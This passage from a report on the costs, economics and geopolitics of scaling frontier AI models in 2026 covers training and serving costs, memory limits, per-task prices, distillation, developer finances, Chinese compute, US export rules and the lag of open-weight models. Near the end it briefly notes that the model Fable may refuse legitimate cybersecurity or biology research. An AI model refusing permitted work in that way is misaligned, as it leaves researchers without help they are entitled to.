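| Harvey LAB (legal work) | GPT-6.2 Sol | 3.0% ($0.33) | 7.7% ($1.29) |

On PRBench, each model gained about three percentage points for roughly four times the cost. With more effort, Sol's score on the legal tasks more than doubled, but on all three tests Sol at its highest effort scored below Opus at its lowest. Longer reasoning did not make up for the other differences between the two models, which could be in the base, the post-training or both.

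Noeri also adapted DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, to each kind of work by improving the model, its data and the surrounding software. The adapted model scored 66.0 per cent on PRBench at about the cost of Opus's lowest setting. Noeri sells this service and chose the tests, so the result may be flattering, but it suggests that specialised training can improve results on a narrow task more than either a stronger general model or longer reasoning.

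RL's effect is hard to separate from that of inference compute. Ord argues that most of the gain from RL comes from teaching models to use longer reasoning productively, with a smaller improvement at a fixed answer length. If he is right, part of RL's contribution in the same-loss comparisons depends on extra inference compute, which users must pay for with every question.

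## What do larger models cost to train and to run?

The developer of a frontier model pays for the final training run, the experiments that come before it, and the chips that serve the model to users. The most expensive final runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but that is a small part of the total. Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026. Serving also limits how large a model can usefully be, because the model's parameters must fit in the fast memory of a group of linked chips. Customers pay more per token for the newest models than they did in 2024, although the price of any given level of capability has fallen very quickly.

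### The final training run

A model's training compute gives a rough estimate of what its final run cost:

cost = training compute / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second, and utilisation is the share of that speed it reaches in practice. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) applies the formula to models from two Chinese companies. For Nvidia's H800 chip, it uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, a utilisation of 15 to 35 per cent in pretraining and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The figures in the table use 25 per cent and $2 an hour.

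| Run | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Base-2 | 2.4 × 10^25 | $54 million |
| Upper limit for most Claude models of 2026 | 10^26 | $225 million |
| GPT-5, if it had followed the old trend | 10^27 | $2.2 billion |

At the extremes of Denain and Wu's assumptions, MAI-Base-2 would have cost from $29 million to $135 million. Microsoft also used newer chips with a different price and speed. Reinforcement learning costs more per operation than pretraining because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Chips reach a lower utilisation when they generate text, and halving the utilisation doubles the cost per operation.

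In 2024, Epoch AI used another method, adding the cost of the energy a training run consumed to the value its hardware lost during it. Across 45 frontier models, the total had grown 2.4-fold a year. Poleg uses Epoch AI's database in *The price of the frontier* to track the cost of the most expensive run to date over time, and finds that this record rose about tenfold between GPT-4 and July 2026, after inflation. That is about twofold a year, far slower than the fivefold annual growth in training compute, partly because newer chips do more operations for each dollar.

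Both methods count only the cost of the time a run uses the chips, but the owner has to pay for the whole data centre before the run begins. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. If the owner wrote off the building and equipment evenly over an assumed lifetime of five years, the site would cost $8.5 billion a year, and a three-month training run that used all of it would cost about $2.1 billion.

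### Experiments and total spending on compute

Developers spend much more on the work that leads up to a final training run than on the run itself. Denain and Wu compared the estimated cost of final runs with total spending on research compute at three companies. The two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company and period | Research compute | Final runs | Share |
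|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its Hailuo video models, whose training compute is uncertain. Without them, the share would be at least 12.2 per cent. All three companies therefore spent most of their research compute budgets on things other than final training runs, such as experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Final runs account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

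Each small test model takes little compute to train. The five in Microsoft's ladder together took less than 4 per cent of MAI-Base-2's training compute. Research becomes expensive because a laboratory has many ideas to test, most of them fail, and the value of some appears only in large runs.

Serving users is the other large expense. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. Anthropic's compute bill was $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, and Downing (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that less than a third of it went to serving customers. That leaves at least $5.9 billion for research and training, about 26 times the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run in the table above.

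Total compute spending is growing faster than the cost of the largest training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023, less than it now spends in a week. OpenAI's compute spending has roughly tripled each year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach $50 billion in 2026.

### Why memory limits a model's size

A group of closely linked chips runs a model efficiently only if the whole model is in the group's fast memory. Otherwise the chips are idle most of the time while parameters arrive from slow storage or another server.

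An older eight-chip server has up to about 1 terabyte of high-bandwidth memory. Nvidia's 72-chip racks have more, with 14 terabytes in the GB200 and 20 in the GB300, and a pod of about 250 of Google's Ironwood chips has about 50. A model with 3 trillion parameters takes up 3 terabytes at 8 bits per parameter, so it would need at least three of the older servers but only about a fifth of a GB200 rack's memory.

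A model that barely fits in the chips' memory is still expensive to serve, because it leaves little room for conversations. On each pass, the chips read the parameters once, read each conversation's data and produce one token per conversation, so fewer conversations mean fewer tokens each time the chips read the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the tokens from several hundred conversations together use nearly all the experts, so the chips have to read almost the entire model on every pass.

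The table shows this calculation for a rack with 14 terabytes of memory. It uses three invented figures: each conversation takes up 10 gigabytes, the rack reads its whole memory in 28 milliseconds, and the rack costs $288 an hour.

| Parameters, 8 bits each | Memory left over | Conversations | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 13 TB | 1,300 | 46,400 | $1.72 |
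| 3 trillion | 11 TB | 1,100 | 39,300 | $2.04 |
| 7 trillion | 7 TB | 700 | 25,000 | $3.20 |
| 10 trillion | 4 TB | 400 | 14,300 | $5.60 |
| 13 trillion | 1 TB | 100 | 3,600 | $22.40 |

The cost of a token is inversely proportional to the memory left over after the parameters are stored. Going from 1 trillion parameters to 7 trillion less than doubles the cost, but going from 7 trillion to 13 trillion multiplies it by seven. This is why, as a rule of thumb, parameters should fill no more than half the memory. At half, a token costs twice as much as it would with a tiny model, and beyond that the cost climbs steeply.

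With a bigger group of chips, the cost per token starts to rise steeply at a larger model size. A model with 10 trillion parameters would fill 71 per cent of the GB200 rack but only 20 per cent of the 50-terabyte pod. If both systems had the same price per terabyte and the same reading speed per terabyte, a token generated on the pod would cost about a third as much as one generated on the rack.

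The calculation so far leaves out arithmetic, which a mixture of experts reduces. During the MAI-Base-2 run, each chip averaged about 4.6 × 10^14 operations per second, which would be 3.3 × 10^16 for a rack of 72. A dense model with 7 trillion parameters needs 14 trillion operations per token, so at that speed the rack could produce about 2,350 tokens per second, at $34 per million. A mixture of experts with the same total size but 100 billion active parameters needs 0.2 trillion operations per token, so the rack could do the arithmetic for more than 160,000 tokens per second. Memory would then be the limit, as in the table, and a million tokens would cost $3.20. Adding experts without increasing the number of active parameters therefore adds little cost beyond the memory to hold them.

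The same limits apply to reinforcement learning, since a model that generates text slowly in use also generates its training attempts slowly. This may be one reason OpenAI never gave GPT-4.5 the RL training that made its smaller models strong. The big racks did not become widely available until months after GPT-4.5's release.

Memory has become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI puts it at 63 per cent of component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open-weight ones. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, while the chips' capacity for arithmetic grew 2.6 times.

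### Prices per token and per task

OpenAI sells models of several sizes, so we can compare what customers pay for larger and smaller ones. In July 2026, it released the GPT-5.6 family, which includes Sol and two smaller models, Terra and Luna. The Decoder reported results from the testing company Artificial Analysis that month.

| Model | Cost per task | Score on the Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|
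| Claude Fable 5 | about $3.10 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.04 | 59 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | about $0.52 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | about $0.21 | not given |

Sol cost customers twice as much as Terra and scored four points higher on the index. Fable 5 cost three times as much as Sol and scored one point higher, although a single index can miss differences that matter to a particular customer.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the same prices as Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. GPT-5.6 Sol cost $4 and $20 at the time, so Astra was 2.5 times as expensive per token. Astra's output price was five times GPT-4o's in late 2024, but below the $60 that OpenAI charged for the original GPT-4.

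The price of a token matters less to a customer than the price of a finished job. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Astra used about a third as many tokens as Sol on coding tasks. If that held for output tokens, then:

output cost per task, relative to Sol = (1/3) × ($50 / $20) ≈ 0.83

By this calculation, Astra's output cost 17 per cent less per task than Sol's. But Artificial Analysis measured a total cost of $7.09 per coding task, about 15 per cent more than for Sol. Since every price was 2.5 times as high, Astra's total token use, weighted by price, was 46 per cent of Sol's, compared with 33 per cent for output alone. Customers also pay for a coding agent to read files and reread its earlier work, mostly at a 90 per cent discount, and Astra's use of these tokens may not have fallen as much as its output. Astra scored 62 on the coding index, seven points above Sol.

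On more general work, Astra saved fewer tokens. In its first results, which OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* reproduces, Artificial Analysis found that Astra performed about as well as Sol on the Intelligence Index and that its higher price outweighed the saving in tokens. Six days after the launch, Artificial Analysis reported that Astra scored six points higher than Sol and cost about 60 per cent more per task. Both models' scores were much lower than before, which suggests that the index had become harder. Whether Astra was worth the extra cost therefore depended on how hard the questions were.

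Two models with the same list price can also cost very different amounts per task. Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on the Intelligence Index at their highest settings, but Astra wrote 27,000 output tokens per task and Fable wrote 78,000. A task cost $3.26 with Astra and $7.63 with Fable. A larger model can be cheaper to use if it needs fewer tokens, which is another reason why price per token is a poor clue to size.

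### The falling price of a fixed capability

These are prices for the best models available at the time. The price of matching an older model has fallen. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In its example, the cost of scoring 75 per cent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, which is much faster than the overall estimate.

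Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year. It cites one study in which the price per token fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, depending on the level of performance, and another that measured the cost of a correct answer. That cost fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of mathematics problems, but only 3.2-fold on the harder AIME competition. Reasoning explains part of the disagreement. If a cheaper model has to write many more tokens to reach the same answer, the price per token falls faster than the price of the answer.

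In the most recent case, from November 2026, Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15 per cent of the cost per task. Astra cost $3.26 per task, so Sol would cost about 49 cents. Astra had been on sale for less than three months. If costs fell 13-fold a year, a drop of that size would take about nine months.

Total spending has not fallen as AI capability has become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) notes that efficiency is making compute much cheaper, but use is growing even faster. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

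### How distillation connects the two trends

In distillation, developers train a small model on the answers of a large, expensive one. The small model can come close to the large one on the kinds of task those answers cover, and it costs less to run because it needs less memory and arithmetic for each token.

Producing the answers costs little compared with training the teacher. In the invented rack example, a model with 10 trillion parameters generates tokens at $5.60 per million, so a trillion tokens of teaching material would cost $5.6 million. A final training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost about 40 times as much. A developer might therefore want a very large model even if few customers would pay to use it directly, as long as it improves the cheaper models that most customers use.

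GPT-6.2 Sol may be an example, since it reached Astra's level soon after Astra appeared. OpenAI could also have reached that level with better data or training methods, and the benchmark results can't show which explanation is right. *The Price of Progress* and Epoch AI's 13-fold estimate likewise measure the combined effect of distillation, better methods, cheaper chips and lower profit margins.

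Competitors can distil a model too. According to Denain and Wu, Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax would have paid about $1.3 million for them, assuming each exchange had 2,000 output tokens, priced at $50 per million tokens. That is 4 per cent of what its final training runs cost.

Falling prices leave the developer of a large model little time to earn back its cost. When the price of a given capability falls 13-fold a year, it halves about every three months. If a developer had to match that fall and sold the same number of tasks each month, its total future revenue from that capability would be less than five months' revenue at the launch price. To earn more, it would have to sell many more tasks or keep producing new capabilities that customers will pay a premium for.

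### Does revenue cover the cost?

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares on the stock market. The 2025 figures below come from a draft prospectus, as reported by the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Compute as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 159% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
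| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | nearly $10 billion | just under 60% |

Serving customers is profitable for Anthropic. By Downing's figures, it cost less than $3 billion in the first half of 2026, or less than 18 per cent of revenue. That is consistent with the margin in the title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. Research compute and other expenses exceeded what remained, leaving Anthropic with an operating loss of about $0.7 billion.

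Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, but lost $567 million in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the company's explanation. Anthropic had bought $5.0 billion of compute at short notice, about half the quarter's total, and such compute "currently costs significantly more" than capacity it books years ahead. It also recorded a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

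Anthropic's much larger net losses in the headlines, $104 billion in nine months, mostly reflect an accounting rule rather than the cost of its models. As the company's value rose, so did the value of notes that investors can convert into its shares, and it had to record the increase as a loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year.

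OpenAI is much further from covering its costs. It had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. The Next Web reported in November that OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. If it does spend $50 billion on compute this year, that will average $12.5 billion a quarter, more than its third-quarter revenue.

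Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are hard to compare directly because the companies count cloud sales differently. When a customer buys tokens through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share (You and Bye, 2026, *An update on AI’s most important number*). Anthropic's revenue therefore looks larger for the same sales. This difference does not explain OpenAI's losses, because counting the full price would also add the cloud provider's share to OpenAI's costs.

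Paying future bills depends on revenue growth that hasn't happened yet. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. According to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), $69.8 billion of this falls due by the end of September 2027, and a total of $447.5 billion, including that sum, by the end of 2030. The $69.8 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Later payments average about $116 billion a year through 2030. For compute to stay at the third quarter's share of revenue, Anthropic would need to take in about $200 billion a year, nearly three times its current rate. Williams (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*.

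Anthropic has grown far faster than that would require. Its revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). But lower prices on new models and discounts for large customers reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, an early sign that falling prices are putting pressure on developers.

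You and Bye describe two possible explanations for the growth. It could be a single spurt that began when coding agents became good enough to be widely useful, in which case it will fade as the market fills up. Or each new level of capability could open another market, and growth could continue for as long as models keep improving. Anthropic must make most of the payments whether or not it uses the compute, so the commitments look affordable if growth continues but dangerous if it fades. At the end of September, the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover about two years of payments at the first year's rate.

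## Who can build and use frontier models as they grow?

Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, train the most capable models. Far more people can use models that are nearly as good, because open-weight models match the best closed ones after roughly three to seven months, depending on the task. Access to the newest models depends on their price, how many chips the developer has available to run them and, since April 2026, the developer's fears about how customers might use them.

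### Who trains at the frontier

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October 2026, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were close behind, both scoring 166. Epoch AI found that every model that led the index between 2023 and the end of 2025 was American, and that Chinese models trailed by 4 to 14 months, averaging seven.

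Owning chips is not enough to join this group. SpaceX, whose AI arm makes Grok, has the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI's speculative estimate of Grok 4's training compute is 5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Yet Grok 4 scored lower on the index, with 147.4 against 150.0 for GPT-5, which was released a month later.

A newcomer could probably raise the money for one final training run, about $225 million for 10^26 FLOP, but it would struggle more to pay for the experiments needed to decide what to run. It would also need researchers who have trained large models before, a supply of reinforcement learning tasks, and chips. It would have to book the chips years ahead to avoid higher prices, as Anthropic found that compute bought at short notice costs significantly more.

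A company can follow the leading AI developers for much less money than it would need to join them. MiniMax and Z.ai (Zhipu) each spent between $100 million and $250 million on research compute in a year and produced competitive open-weight models. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

### China's compute gap

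One of China's largest AI data centres is Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity for Epoch AI from satellite images. They counted the cooling units on the roofs and calculated how much heat these could remove, which limits how much power the servers inside can use. Their estimate for four buildings was 286 megawatts. They used Huawei's sales figures to infer which chips the buildings probably contained.

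Three of Horinger's buildings were running, with about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of an older type. Each 910C has about three-quarters of the computing capacity of an Nvidia H100, so the site had the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is 7 per cent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind until at least 2028. Only two of the other Chinese sites they examined were likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

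The table shows how long each site would take to complete a training run if it did nothing else and used its chips as efficiently as Microsoft did for MAI-Base-2.

| Training compute | Horinger | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 78 days | 6 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 2.1 years | 55 days |

Horinger is therefore big enough, in theory, to train most of the Claude models released in 2026, which took less than 10^26 FLOP each. Huawei's chips may be harder to use efficiently, but the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. The chip shortage limits other work more than it limits the final training run. A developer with few chips tests fewer ideas and has to choose between research and serving customers.

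The national totals are just as uneven. All the 910C chips Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026 would have about 60 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2. Huawei's main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much in 2026, and expects the ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. But Nvidia's chips get nearly three times as much computation from each gigabyte as Huawei's, and that lead should grow to nine times by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory that year, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

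### The US rule on remote use of chips

Chinese developers have made up part of the shortage by renting Nvidia chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts this capacity at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026, or twelve times Horinger's, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

Renting computing power was generally legal. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held since 2009 that providing it over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. BIS narrowed that position in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Anyone supplying advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to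 companies headquartered in China.

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. On that many chips, the MAI-Base-2 run would take more than five years. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's work among connected sites, because BIS counts the sites together, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres that already serve large Chinese customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also extended its licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the user is American-owned.

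Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who say Moonshot expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. The rule doesn't cut off that computing entirely, since BIS can grant licences.

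A longer interval between releases matters because a model falls further behind the frontier every day until its successor arrives. If each new Kimi model were two months behind the frontier when it came out, Moonshot's best model would be five months behind on average with a release every six months, and eight months behind with one a year.

Moonshot's access to chips was already in dispute. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said that the company had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", in breach of export rules. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) adds that Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Stan (2026) reported for The Next Web that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed with the White House's account.

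American export policy has loosened as well as tightened. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing exports of H200-class chips to China case by case instead of presuming denial, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Council on Foreign Relations warned in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that three million H200s would give China more AI computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

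### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The October 2025 figure was about three months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives a later figure from a different index, the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. On 3 December, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November.

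Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity, as Barry found for Epoch AI using Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The British government's AI Security Institute had already tested the model's predecessor, GLM-5.2, and found it four months behind on narrow tasks and seven months behind on long attacks on simulated networks.

| What the tests covered | Date | Lag |
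|---|---|---|
| General capability (ECI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| General capability (Progress Index) | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Assembling furniture, from photographs | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Cybersecurity (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The general figures for the gap between open and closed models may be too low. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, compared results on public benchmarks with results on private ones, which developers cannot tune their models to. The gap was almost twice as large on the private benchmarks, which would turn four months into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often access open models through outside hosting companies, and if these companies serve a degraded version, the gap looks wider than it is.

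Measuring the lag in months also doesn't show the difference in what the models can do, which can be large even when the lag is short. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the Progress Index, and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The frontier had risen by up to 31 points in three months. The method also counts only models on sale, so it excludes any that laboratories are using privately.

### Ergo, a cheaper and weaker model

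Amazon released the weights of its Ergo model on 1 December. Raschka found that it was the best American open-weight model and matched the level Claude Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. The Rundown AI reported in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) that Ergo passed 65 per cent of tasks on Amazon's own coding test and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85 per cent, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

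Ergo fails more than twice as often as Opus. Whether that matters depends on the customer's ability to detect failures. A programmer with good automatic tests could try every task on Ergo first and pass only the failures to Opus. If Opus can do everything Ergo can, this would finish the same 85 per cent of tasks as Opus alone, at 45 per cent of the cost. A customer without such tests would have to check all of Ergo's work by hand, which could easily wipe out the saving.

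### Do larger frontier models widen the lag?

Open-weight developers have so far needed surprisingly little compute to come close to frontier models. As those models grow, copying them should take more compute, which most of these developers lack. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its speculative figure for GPT-5. K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. If better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of 2.5 a year, they would account for a factor of only about 1.5 in that time. The rest must have come from something else, perhaps a more efficient design, reinforcement learning that used less compute, or distillation.

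American officials and companies blame distillation. Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable on a large scale to build Kimi K3, changing how it accessed the model to avoid detection. Kimi K3 came out only about five weeks after Fable 5 became generally available. If the accusation is true, distillation probably contributed to the last stages of training, and Moonshot still had to build a strong base model.

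So far the lag has not clearly widened. Epoch AI's estimate rose from 3 months to 4, but AISI's estimate for cybersecurity fell from 6–10 months to 4–7. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind, even though both had to catch up with the Fable models, which are probably larger than Anthropic's earlier ones.

Catching up could be harder in the next year, because distillation and access to chips are becoming more restricted. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One person told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation had helped to delay it, and that the new chip rule could push it into 2027. Z.ai instead released GLM-5.4, based on an existing 750-billion-parameter model, and says a new design makes it as good as models three or four times larger. If that is true, the chip shortage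 has also pushed Z.ai to make its models more efficient.

### Price and scarce capacity

Price is the main limit for most people who cannot use a frontier model as much as they would like, but cheaper models are often nearly as good. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on the Intelligence Index, at 60 per cent of the price.

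A developer may also lack the chips to serve everyone who is willing to pay. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Developers can respond by raising prices, limiting how much each customer uses or releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Large models worsen the shortage because they leave less memory for conversations.

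### Restricted release

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but offered it only to selected organisations. AISI found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cybersecurity skill since it began testing. A model that can find software weaknesses helps both the people who repair them and those who exploit them, so a developer may want defenders to have it first. Mythos Preview was also expensive to use, and a shortage of chips could also have led Anthropic to limit access, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. OpenAI, by contrast, put GPT-5.5 on sale that April.

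On 9 November, Anthropic then released the same underlying model under two names (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic, 2026). Anyone can buy Fable, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The difference in access therefore doesn't depend on the model's size or on how much a customer can pay.

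Restricting access in this way gains time, but perhaps not much. If open-weight models lag by six to seven months, they would reach Mythos Preview's level in cybersecurity in October or November 2026. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 could already turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* notes that users can easily bypass a downloaded model's safeguards because nobody controls access to it. However, keeping Mythos from the public may lengthen the lag a little, because competitors can't distil a model they can't query.

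### Academic and independent researchers

No university can afford to train at the frontier, but small experiments are affordable. A student can compare datasets or optimisers with 10^19 FLOP, which costs about $22 at the rate used above for a final run. A well-funded group can fit scaling laws with 10^22 FLOP, which costs about $22,000 at the same rate. Neither can check whether the results hold in a run 10,000 times larger. Public funding can pay for somewhat larger runs. Mozilla describes a Swiss consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code.

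Open weights matter more to researchers than to most users, because a researcher who has them can study a model's internal workings, measure its loss, retrain it, and repeat the experiment years later. A company can withdraw a closed model, as OpenAI did when it ended developers' access to GPT-4.5 after less than five months. But none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires, so outsiders can't tell whether a model was trained on a test's questions.

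The best open models are also becoming hard to run because of their size. At 8 bits per parameter, Ergo's 1.1 trillion parameters need 1.1 terabytes of memory, more than a server with eight H100s has. Ivanov had to leave DeepSeek V4 Pro out of his comparison of open models for much the same reason.

Careful studies of closed models quickly become expensive. Running 10,000 tasks on Fable 5.1 would cost about $76,000 at $7.63 per task, its average on the Intelligence Index. If the price of that capability fell 13-fold in a year, the same study would cost about $6,000, but the companies would already have replaced the model it described. Restricted release also hinders independent researchers in cybersecurity or biology, because Fable may refuse legitimate work and they may have no organisation through which to apply for Mythos.

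### Does scale concentrate power or spread it?

People who expect concentration point out that a benchmark score measures one copy of a model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argued that China would probably match American models that year, but that the United States would keep the more important advantage of owning far more chips. If two countries have equally good models, the one with ten times the computing capacity can run ten times as many agents. The leading companies can also use their newest models in their own research before anyone else has them. METR attributed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to that kind of help. If METR is right, a lead of a few months could grow.

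The opposite view is that scale only decides who gets a capability first. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. They also describe investors' fear that models will become interchangeable, ruining the leading companies' profit margins. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip matched frontier models from at most a year earlier.

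The second view fits ordinary work better, because a firm that wants its invoices processed loses little by waiting four months. The first view is stronger when most of the value comes from being early, as in finding software weaknesses before an attacker does, or when the quantity of work matters.

The spread of capability also depends on a handful of companies that can afford to train large models and are willing to give them away. Most of the best of these models are Chinese. In July, Kimi K3 set off a debate in Silicon Valley over whether the United States should ban such models, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. Mozilla says that Washington considered a ban and decided against it. The chip rule could still reduce the supply of these models. If Moonshot and Z.ai release models half as often, American universities and start-ups that rely on them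 will also wait longer for new ones.

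## What could limit further scaling?

Chips, electricity, money and training text are growing scarcer relative to what developers want. On current estimates, these shortages are more likely to slow the growth of training runs than to stop it, starting in about 2028. Developers could also choose to stop scaling sooner. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that they agree on common limits to pretraining loss, and Anthropic postponed its next large run by at least six weeks.

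### Chips

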